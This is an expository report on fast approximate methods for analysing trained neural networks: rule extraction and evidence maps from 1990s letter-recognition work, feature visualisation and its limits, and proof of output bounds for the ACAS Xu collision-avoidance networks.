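# Fast approximate analysis of large neural networks before deployment

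## What it means to analyse a trained network, and why exact analysis does not scale

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so its developers must use the examples, the weights and some test scores to judge how it will behave on untested inputs. Analysing a trained network means working out its rule, or some property of the rule. An analysis is white-box if it uses the network's weights or internal values as well as its inputs and outputs.

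Researchers can analyse very small networks exactly, but they approximate for large ones. They were using approximations by the mid-1990s on networks that recognised letters, and by 2026 approximate internal analysis was part of the release assessment of one of the most capable language models. How far a release decision can rely on such an analysis depends on how much accuracy the approximation loses and whether anyone has measured that loss.

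### A network small enough to read

A network consists of units, or neurons, in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to it (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). The output is the unit's activation. The most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU unit is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

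Here is a complete network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU units and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

The weights are the multipliers (1 for each input, then 1 and −2 in the last line), and the −1 in the second line is a constant, the bias. One run from input to output is a forward pass. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, four forward passes give the whole behaviour of the network:

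| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

A backward pass goes through the same arithmetic in reverse and computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, activation or weight. In the last row of the table, where both units are on, the output rises at rate 1 with h₁ and falls at rate 2 with h₂. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each feed both units, so the output changes at rate 1 − 2 = −1 with each input. Training uses the gradient to determine how to adjust each weight. The backward pass is useful for analysis because a single pass computes all these rates.

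An analyst can use the rates to estimate the effect of a larger change by multiplying each rate by the size of the change and adding the results. Starting from the last row, the estimate for switching x₁ to 0 is that the output rises by 1, which matches the table. For switching both inputs to 0, the estimate is a rise of 2, but the output does not change, because h₂ turns off halfway along and the rates are different from there on. Montavon and colleagues point out that the higher-order terms left out of this first-order estimate are typically not zero, so it explains the output only in part.

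### The rule a network has learned

The rule from inputs to outputs that a network has in fact learned is its hypothesis, a word that researchers applied to letter-recognition networks in 1995 and 1996. The hypothesis may differ from the rule that the trainers intended. Suppose they wanted the small network above to output 1 for "exactly one input is on" and 0 otherwise. It passes all four possible tests on binary inputs. Given the inputs 2 and 2, it outputs −2, and that too is part of its hypothesis. (Some authors use the word differently. For Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, a hypothesis is an analyst's guess about what a group of units detects.)

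Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to show why test scores do not identify the "decision rule" a network implements. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned where the objects were. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or location would all have passed the original test.

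Detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays is much closer to a real deployment decision. In 2020 several groups reported networks that did this with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way. They took their images from a collection of 408 positives, gathered from publications and websites, and a collection of 112,120 negatives from one American hospital. The networks scored well on held-out images from these collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from a hospital system in Valencia, Spain.

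To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which use gradients to score each pixel's contribution to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the small markers that show which side of the patient is which. The style of these markers differed between the two collections. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image (13.85 in log odds) and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image (−5.63). Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect.

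That exchange involved only one pair of images, so alone it is weak evidence about the networks in general, but together with the drop in performance in Valencia it is fairly convincing. To check whether the Spanish labels caused the drop, the researchers counted as positive only the images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap remained. They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as old ones. A diagnostic network that relied on such cues might therefore pass an external test despite having learned the wrong rule, so better testing may not be enough.

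The hypothesis need not be a single compact rule, either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 109 million weights on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions for unseen solar systems had an R² (the share of variation they account for) above 0.9999. They then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that would reproduce its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, one of which was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The search recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The extra training altered the network, so the five formulas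 describe how it extrapolates to a new task and do not directly show the rule it used for orbits. Even so, they give little support to the idea that predicting orbits accurately requires a general law of gravity.

### What an exact answer costs

The most direct exact description of a network is a table like the one above, with a row for every possible input. A network that takes images of 8 by 8 black or white pixels has 64 binary inputs, so its table has 2⁶⁴ rows, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion forward passes a second, filling it in would take about 585 years. The table for a language model would be far larger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of only ten tokens.

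The forward pass is a convenient unit of computation for all such comparisons because it does not depend on the hardware. It translates into floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. A forward pass takes roughly two FLOPs per weight, or roughly two per weight for each token in a language model that uses every weight. A backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass.

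No table can list every input when the inputs are continuous, but ReLU networks can be analysed exactly in another way. Each unit either outputs zero or passes on its sum, so for any fixed choice of which units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. In the small network, let s = x₁ + x₂. If s is below 0, both units are off and y = 0. If s is between 0 and 1, only h₁ is on and y = s. If s is above 1, both units are on and y = 2 − s. These three formulas define the network's hypothesis for every pair of numbers.

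A larger network may need an impractical number of formulas. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, so the maximum doubles with every unit added. Not all of these patterns occur. In the small network, h₂ cannot be on while h₁ is off, so only three of the four patterns are possible. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that usually far fewer patterns occur than the maximum, with an average of at most around Nᵈ/d! for a network with N units and d inputs. In experiments on handwritten digits, they counted the patterns in two-dimensional slices of the input space and found about N²/2, a number that changed little during training. For 60 units that is 1,800 patterns, compared with a maximum of about 10¹⁸.

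This helps less than one would hope, because the number of inputs is in the exponent. For 1,000 units and 64 continuous inputs, the same calculation gives about 8 × 10¹⁰² formulas, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still too many to list.

Exact analysis is therefore practical when the network is small or the question is narrow. In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini turn a network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU unit gets one such variable for "on" or "off". A solver finds a pattern of on and off units that some input can produce, and the method records the network's linear formula for that pattern and the region where it holds. It then adds a constraint that excludes the pattern and repeats the search until no patterns remain.

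One of Dethise and Canini's examples is Pensieve, a network that picks the bit rate for streaming video from 25 inputs, with hidden layers of 768 and 128 units. They fixed 23 of the inputs at their average values and mapped the choice of bit rate over the other two, the amount of video in the buffer and the speed of the connection. The network switched directly from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second, without choosing the available setting of 1,200 anywhere between those two regions. No number of test runs could have established this, because any untested input might have been an exception.

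Their examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but the solving time has no upper limit, and network size predicted it poorly. They state that the method does not apply to computer vision or language models. Even counting the linear regions, without describing any of them, is impractical for many networks, so *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the count from a sample of patterns.

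The default alternative to exact analysis is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, whatever the size of the network. However, an output that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not turn up in a million runs.

### Judging an approximation

Faster methods differ so much in their mechanics that a comparison needs common terms. Four questions provide them:

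1. What exact quantity does the analyst want?
2. What does the method compute in its place?
3. How large is the resulting error, and how did anyone measure it?
4. What decision can the result inform?

Sellam and colleagues built a system that scores how closely a unit's activations follow a concept, such as the keyword SELECT in database queries, over an entire test set. The system reads the data in portions and can stop once the score has settled to within a threshold that the user chooses. The error is the difference from the score on the full set, which anyone can obtain by letting the run finish. With all its optimisations, including the reuse of stored results, the system ran up to 72 times faster than a standard script. Its scores can help a researcher choose which units to study, but they would be weak grounds for releasing a network, because a statistical association does not establish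 that the network uses the unit to represent the concept.

Approximate methods differ most in what they guarantee about their error. Some provide a proven bound. For example, if both inputs of the small network lie between 0 and 1, then h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y = h₁ − 2h₂ must lie between −2 and 2. This bound holds for every permitted input, but it is loose because it ignores the link between h₁ and h₂. The true range is 0 to 1. A developer who had to show that the output never exceeds 1.5 could not do so from this bound, although the network meets the requirement. Dethise and Canini warn that overapproximation can lead to the rejection of sound networks in this way, while underapproximation can leave faults undetected. The counts by Serra and Ramalingam have a weaker guarantee, a lower bound that holds with a certain probability.

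More often, researchers measure the error on test cases by computing the exact answer where that is feasible and comparing it with the estimate. Two forward passes were enough to show that the gradient estimate above was off by 2 for one change and exact for another. A measured error is good evidence about cases like those tested, but, as with the X-ray networks' scores, there is no guarantee that later cases will be similar.

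Some errors have never been measured, often because the exact answer cannot be obtained. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used the simplest way to learn a network's rule, which is to ask for it. They gave three language models 480 puzzles in which the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another, and had each model state its rule along with its answer. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, solved about as many puzzles as people did when it received the grids as text. About 27% of its correct answers came with a stated rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people (whose rules were unclear or missing in roughly a fifth of cases). The stated rules matched the grids that the models produced in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. They did not compare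 the rules with the computation inside the models, which are proprietary, so it is unknown how far a stated rule departs from the one the model used.

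## Letter-recognition networks, 1995–1996: drawing the pattern a network expects

By the early 1990s engineers were using neural networks to recognise patterns, detect faults and control industrial machinery, but they had few ways to check what a finished network had learned. Graham Fletcher, a doctoral student at Loughborough University of Technology in England, worked on this problem with his supervisor, Chris Hinde. In *Producing evidence for the hypotheses of large neural networks*, Fletcher and Hinde (1996) described a fast approximate method for calculating the input pattern most closely tied to a given output. For a network that recognises a letter, the result is a drawing of the letter. They argued that a drawing that looks right is evidence that the network has learned the correct hypothesis, while one that looks wrong suggests which training examples to add. Fletcher's thesis, *A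 Study of the Design and Analysis of Feed Forward Neural Networks* (1995), sets out the method and its experiments, and the account below follows it rather than the article.

### From neurons to rules

Fletcher began with an exact method that treated each neuron as a switch, outputting 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a switch computes a Boolean function, a rule built from "and", "or" and "not". The real neurons used a smooth S-shaped function rather than a sharp threshold, but training makes the weights so large that nearly every output is close to 0 or 1.

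Take a neuron whose inputs, I₁ to I₄, have the weights 9, 4, 6 and 7, with a threshold of 14. The algorithm looks for the smallest sets of inputs that push the sum over the threshold. I₁ and I₃ give 15, I₁ and I₄ give 16, and I₂, I₃ and I₄ together give 17. Removing any input from one of these sets brings the sum below 14, and no other set has this property, so the neuron's rule is

(I₁ and I₃) or (I₁ and I₄) or (I₂ and I₃ and I₄).

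Each bracket is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. When an input has a negative weight, the algorithm replaces the input with its opposite ("not I₁"), makes the weight positive and raises the threshold to match. Substituting the neurons' rules into one another produces a rule for the whole network.

For a neuron with n inputs, the search can take up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps, about a quarter of Fletcher's estimate for tabulating every input and simplifying the table. He considered the search intractable above 40 inputs. At 40, the worst case is about 550 billion steps. Two earlier papers reprinted in the thesis gave lower limits, one of 20 inputs and the other of not many more than 12. People lose track of the rules well below these limits. The rule for one character-recognition network had several thousand conjunctions. An earlier Loughborough project had tried a more compact notation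 that used statements such as "at least two of these three inputs are on", with each input appearing only once. This notation could express every neuron with up to three inputs, but Fletcher found a neuron with four inputs that it could not express.

The exact rules were useful for small networks. Messom (1992), in *Engineering reliable neural network systems*, had proposed a way to design networks so that an engineer could understand their total behaviour, and had applied it to a machine that dispenses adhesive. Fletcher converted a Loughborough network for this task into a set of rules that could have replaced the network.

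He also analysed a network that Zhang and Grant had trained in 1989 to balance a pole on a motorised cart. The network had kept the pole up in various circumstances. It had six yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the top of the pole was to the right and whether the pole was falling, and it pushed the cart either right or left. According to the extracted rule, the network pushed right in three situations, all with the top of the pole to the right, and left in every other situation.

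The task is left-right symmetric, so a correct rule should be too, but this one is not. The network sometimes pushes left when the pole leans right, which can slow a pole that is about to swing past the vertical, but it never pushes right when the pole leans left. This fault could be found without waiting for the pole to fall. Fletcher thought it unsurprising that training had missed this case, because it is uncommon, and suggested changing the training to make it occur.

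The same example shows how approximation can hide a fault. To make rules readable, Fletcher borrowed a technique from image processing and deleted the longest conjunctions, which cover the fewest input patterns. At an intermediate stage the rule is still lopsided, but at the last stage it becomes "push right if the top of the pole is to the right, otherwise push left". Fletcher took this as a sign that the network was basically correct, and it is what a person would do first. The final rule is symmetrical, though, so an engineer who saw only that version would have missed the fault.

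### From rules to a picture

A rule made up of several thousand conjunctions is of little use for checking whether a network recognises the letter E. Fletcher therefore replaced it with a map that gives each pixel one number, its "evidence" for the output.

The calculation starts with a single neuron. For each input, count the input patterns that make the output true while that input is on, and subtract the number that make it true while that input is off. Fletcher called the result the index. His example is the function

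(I₁ and I₂ and I₃) or (I₂ and not I₃ and not I₄) or (not I₁ and I₂ and I₄) or (I₁ and not I₂ and not I₃ and I₄),

which is true for seven of the sixteen possible patterns. Dividing each index by the sum of their sizes, here 8, gives the evidence.

| Input | True outputs with input on | True outputs with input off | Index | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I₁ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.125 |
| I₂ | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.625 |
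| I₃ | 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.125 |
| I₄ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.125 |

The weights themselves would be a poor substitute for a drawing of the expected pattern, because a neuron can compute "A and B" with one weight several thousand times the other, although both inputs matter equally.

To get from neurons to the network, the method works backwards from the output. If a hidden neuron supplies half the evidence for the output, and a pixel supplies a fifth of the evidence for that hidden neuron, the pixel supplies a tenth of the evidence for the output along this route. The method multiplies along each route and adds the results over all routes. (Relevance propagation, a later technique that Montavon and colleagues describe, has a similar form but divides up the output for one particular input.)

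To avoid counting patterns for neurons with many inputs, Fletcher estimated the evidence from the conjunctions. A conjunction of N terms holds for 1/2ᴺ of all patterns, since each term halves the number. An input that the conjunction does not mention is on in half of those patterns and off in the rest, so the conjunction adds nothing to that input's index. The approximation gives each term in an N-term conjunction a weight of 1/2ᴺ, with a minus sign if the term is a "not", and adds up the weights for each input. In the example, I₂ receives 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/16 = 5/16, and the other three inputs receive 1/16, −1/16 and 1/16. These numbers are exactly proportional to the indices because no pattern satisfies more than one of the conjunctions.

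When conjunctions overlap, the approximation counts some patterns twice. The function "A or (B and C)" is true for five patterns, and the indices for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 1, so the true evidence is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The approximation estimates 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The error comes from the pattern with all three inputs on, which satisfies both conjunctions.

The conjunctions in a single neuron's rule overlap whenever there is more than one. Each weight is either positive or negative, so each input appears either always plain or always negated, and some pattern satisfies all the conjunctions together. Fletcher's four-input example cannot come from a single neuron, because I₁ counts towards the output in one conjunction and against it in another. For the neuron with weights 9, 4, 6 and 7, the exact evidence is 0.42, 0.08, 0.25 and 0.25, and the approximation gives 0.36, 0.09, 0.27 and 0.27.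 The approximation ranks the inputs correctly but understates the strongest, as it did for A.

Fletcher checked the approximation on randomly generated neurons with five inputs. He plotted the estimates against the true values and judged them reasonably close, without giving an average or a maximum error. The neurons in his letter networks had 10 or 16 inputs, few enough to count the patterns exactly, so he could have run a more relevant check on those neurons.

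The approximation also may only halve the work, because it starts from the list of conjunctions, which can take 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps to produce, compared with 2ⁿ patterns for the exact count. Most of the saving comes from analysing the neurons one at a time. A network with 64 binary inputs has 2⁶⁴ input patterns, but analysing its twelve hidden neurons, with 16 inputs each, takes fewer than 400,000 steps in total. A hidden neuron connected to all 64 pixels would make the method impractical again.

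Working neuron by neuron introduces a separate error, which the test on five-input neurons could not detect. Suppose one hidden neuron computes "A or B", another computes "A and C", and the output neuron requires both. B does not affect the output, which is on exactly when A and C are both on. Passing the evidence back still assigns 0.5 to A and 0.25 each to B and C, even if the evidence for each neuron is exact. This happens because the multiplication does not account for both hidden neurons depending on A.

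### The letter E

Fletcher's first test network had a five-by-four grid of cells and 12 hidden neurons, each wired to 10 randomly chosen cells. The training set contained every combination of bars that fits the grid, and only the E was a correct example. The resulting map reproduced the E faithfully, which Fletcher took as strong evidence for the method.

Fletcher then added the mirror image of every training example, so the network had to accept an E facing either way. Cells that are on in only one of the two versions received almost no evidence. He thought this was correct, because such a cell does not help on its own to decide whether the figure is an E. But three horizontal bars with no upright stroke fit this map as well as an E does, and the training set counted that figure as wrong. So the network had learned something about the upright stroke that the map does not show.

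The most realistic test used handwriting. Two people each wrote 12 versions of the letter E and 12 other shapes, and Fletcher trained a separate network on each person's examples. Each network had 64 inputs and 12 hidden neurons, with each hidden neuron wired to 16 randomly chosen inputs. Both networks classified all of their own training examples correctly, so their training scores could not distinguish them. One network's map had begun to resemble an E, while the other's was so poor that Fletcher thought the network needed a lot more training. He concluded that the first network had formed the better hypothesis.

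He did not report how either network performed on new letters, and the one with the worse map might have recognised just as many. For example, one writer's Es may have varied more in size and position, which would blur a map of average influence even if the network had coped with the variation. The random wiring may also have contributed to the difference. With 12 neurons that each take 16 of the 64 pixels, an average of about two pixels reach no neuron, and training cannot give them any influence. Testing the networks on a few dozen new letters from each writer would have given the comparison some support.

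Even a perfect map would not always show which function a network computes. For "A and B" the only true pattern has both inputs on, so each index is 1. For "A or B" there are three true patterns. Each input is on in two of them and off in one, so each index is 2 − 1 = 1. The two functions therefore have the same evidence, 0.5 for each input. This contradicts Fletcher's statement that the indices uniquely identify any function a single neuron can compute; they do so only in combination with the total number of true outputs. "And" and "or" have matching indices for any number of inputs. A network that requires every cell of the E and a network that accepts any one of those cells can therefore have the same map, a flawless E, although the second would accept almost any mark on the page.

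A blank map can be equally misleading. A network that computes parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs are on, would fail an inspection of its map even if it worked perfectly. With two inputs, parity is the "exactly one" function of the small network in the previous section. Each input is on in half of the patterns with a true output, so every index is zero. Passing evidence back through the hidden neurons also gives zero, because "A or B" adds 0.25 to each input and "A and B" subtracts 0.25.

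The index also gives equal weight to every pattern of on and off inputs, most of which look nothing like handwriting, so a fault that affects only a common style of E might change the map very little. The maps are therefore reasonable aids for choosing the next training examples, where a wrong guess wastes some training time, but they would be weak evidence that a letter reader is ready for use.

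Later work on rule extraction made the approximation error easier to measure. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, derived decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions, from trained networks. His algorithms use only the network's outputs and also work for other black-box classifiers. Unlike a map of evidence, a tree makes predictions, so its fidelity can be measured as the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. In tests on 16 real-world datasets, the extracted trees predicted more accurately than trees built directly from the data and kept a high fidelity to the networks.

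### Letting the gradient draw

Researchers later found a way to compute an expected pattern without extracting any rules. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the basic procedure, which dates from work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. The analyst chooses a unit, starts from some input x, and uses a backward pass to find how the unit's activation f would change with each pixel. A small step in the direction of increase gives a new input:

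x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this many times produces an input that activates the unit strongly. Each step costs about as much as three forward passes, so 500 steps cost as much as 1,500, and no part of the calculation doubles when a neuron gains an input. The technique is called activation maximisation, and the images it produces are feature visualisations.

In general the search finds only a local maximum, an input that no small change can improve. In the small network of the previous section, the output rises as x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 1 and then falls, so every pair of numbers that adds up to 1 is a maximum. A search with small steps ends at about 0.45 and 0.55 if it starts at 0.2 and 0.3, and at about 0.95 and 0.05 if it starts at 0.9 and 0. It does not move if it starts from negative numbers, because both units are off and the gradient is zero. The pair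 0.45 and 0.55 activates the output as strongly as 1 and 0 do, but hardly anyone would guess from it that the network detects when exactly one of two binary inputs is on.

The problem is worse with images. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation often produces fine, high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. Analysts therefore add constraints. In *SALVE* (2025), the search penalises large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and it randomly transforms the image at every step so that fragile patterns do not survive. The researchers applied this search to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features that people can try to interpret.

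These constraints make it unclear how much of the picture comes from the network. Montavon and colleagues set the problem out by writing the target as

log p(class | x) + log p(x).

The first term is the network's confidence that x belongs to the class. The second comes from an "expert", a separate model of what ordinary images look like. They produced pictures of handwritten digits with a simple penalty in place of the expert, with an expert, and with a generator network that can only draw digit-like images. The network classified all the pictures with full certainty, but only the expert and the generator made them sharp and realistic. They warn that an expert fitted too closely to the data can hide a network's failures. In Fletcher's setting, a strong enough model of handwriting would draw a tidy E even if the network's hypothesis were poor. They consider a weak expert safer for checking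 a network, such as one that only favours natural colours. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases.

Pictures also depend on how well the search suits the type of network. For *SpiderNets* (2025), researchers trained several vision networks to predict how much fear an image provokes in people. They used identical settings to generate 500 pictures for each of two networks, ResNet and ConvNeXtV2. ResNet gave usable pictures, while ConvNeXtV2 gave iridescent patterns that people could barely interpret. The researchers attributed this to the search, which they thought needed stronger constraints for ConvNeXtV2. An inspector who read these patterns the way Fletcher read his second writer's map would have blamed the network instead of the search.

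Choosing among several pictures of the same unit brings in the analyst's expectations. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies a network that predicts responses in the human brain. When the researchers maximised the predicted response of a region known to respond to faces, every run produced a face-like image, but the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most recognisable. They recommend picking representative images by inspection. That is sensible for illustrating a unit whose function is already known, but when the question is whether the network has learned the right rule, picking the image that looks most like the expected answer assumes what the test is meant to establish. The researchers also caution that the optimised images exceed anything in natural data, so they may reflect quirks of the network more than what the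 region encodes.

An experiment with human participants can replace some of this judgement. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants receive three hints, including a generated picture, about a visual element that a network responds to, and mark where the element is most pronounced in an image. Their success depends on whether they can use the hints, not on the analyst's opinion of the picture. Their success does not show whether the network processes the generated picture the way it processes photographs.

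Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether the picture drawn for a unit shows what the unit responds to in photographs. If it does, the picture for a "cat" unit should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They used the similarity between natural images of the same class as the upper limit for a good picture. Ordinary networks processed the pictures largely along different paths from natural images. They also showed that someone with access to a network can change these pictures almost at will while leaving the network's behaviour on ordinary images nearly unchanged.

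Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if units that behave differently can have the same picture. Fletcher's maps are unreliable in this sense, because the evidence for "A and B" is identical to the evidence for "A or B". Geirhos and colleagues proved that pictures made by activation maximisation can reliably describe only an extremely small set of functions, which excludes networks about which the analyst knows nothing beforehand. In a conference summary of *Don't trust your eyes*, they recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses about it, and advise against using it to confirm them.

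They propose building more structure into networks so that the pictures become more reliable. Messom and Fletcher had argued for designed networks in the 1990s for a similar reason, preferring those in which each neuron stands for one simple concept. Fletcher acknowledged that a designed network can fail completely when damaged, while one that spreads its information over many neurons degrades slowly.

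## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: proving bounds on the output

A picture of the pattern a network responds to can suggest a fault but cannot rule one out. In some applications, ruling out a particular fault matters most. A collision-avoidance system, for instance, should never report a clear path when another aircraft is directly ahead. That requirement concerns a small part of what the network has learned, and a computer can sometimes prove that the network meets it for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs.

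The standard test case for such proofs is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An exact analysis of them took days of computing in 2017. Researchers have since used the networks to measure how much time approximate bounds can save.

### The networks and their requirements

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns of possible midair collisions. ACAS Xu belongs to a newer family of such systems and advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn left or right. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analyses a prototype that replaces the table with 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

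Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU units in total, and about 13,000 weights.

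Previous certification work had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because the inputs are continuous, so a fault could lie between the tested points. They wrote down ten properties and tried to prove each one. The table lists seven.

| Property | Networks | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
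| 2. Under similar conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
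| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Proving the other three properties, each for a single network, took another 83 hours. The finished calculations took about ten days in total. For property 8, the calculation produced an input on which the network contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

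### Searching for a violation

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, checks each property by searching for a violation. It combines the equations for the network's weighted sums with the limits on the inputs and the negation of the property, then looks for values that satisfy all of them. Any such values are a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. If no such values exist, the property holds.

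Without the ReLU units, this would be a linear programming problem, which the simplex method can solve. Reluplex extends that method. It gives each unit two variables, one for its input sum and one for its output, and at first allows them to take values that violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one by one. After five repairs to the same unit, it splits the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off.

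Splitting on all 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them because each split narrows the range of values that other units can take, and a unit whose sum can no longer be negative must be on. Often, splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others. In tests on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours each, the commercial solver Gurobi finished three. Reluplex finished all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

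No such improvement is likely to work for every network, because Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one forward pass, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks for a choice of true and false that satisfies all of them. The proof turns the puzzle into a network. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

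y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU unit can compute the "or" in a clause. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and its output reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

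The time also depends heavily on the size of the input region. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same when each input value changes by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, it took about four hours.

### Bounding the output layer by layer

A faster approach is to compute outer limits on the output instead of its exact range. The simplest version, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible value of every unit through the network. Take

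y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the interval for y runs from 0 to 2. The true maximum is 1, because y = |x|. The interval is too wide because the calculation allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

A linear relaxation avoids this mistake by keeping track of x. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the function never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

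ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is exact.

From below, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. The two-input network at the start of this report computes h₁ = max(0, s), h₂ = max(0, s − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂, where s = x₁ + x₂. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval bounds could not show that y stays below 1.5. In that range s is never negative, so h₁ = s. Since h₂ ≥ α(s − 1),

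y ≤ s − 2α(s − 1).

With α = 0 the right-hand side is s, and with α = 1 it is 2 − s. Either can be as high as 2. With α = ½, s cancels out and y ≤ 1. This bound is the true maximum of y, and it proves the requirement.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a method that does this for whole networks. To find an upper bound, CROWN starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line, which leaves a linear formula in the values of the layer before. It repeats this step until the formula depends only on the inputs. The formula reaches its maximum when each input with a positive coefficient is at its highest value and each input with a negative coefficient is at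 its lowest. CROWN chooses the lines separately for each unit and can also handle smooth activation functions.

These methods always err in the same direction, because their outer limits contain every output the network can produce, along with some it cannot. If nothing inside the limits breaks the requirement, the network never breaks it, however loose the limits are. Estimates of average behaviour provide no such guarantee. If the limits extend past the requirement, either the network breaks it or the limits are too loose, and the bound alone does not show which.

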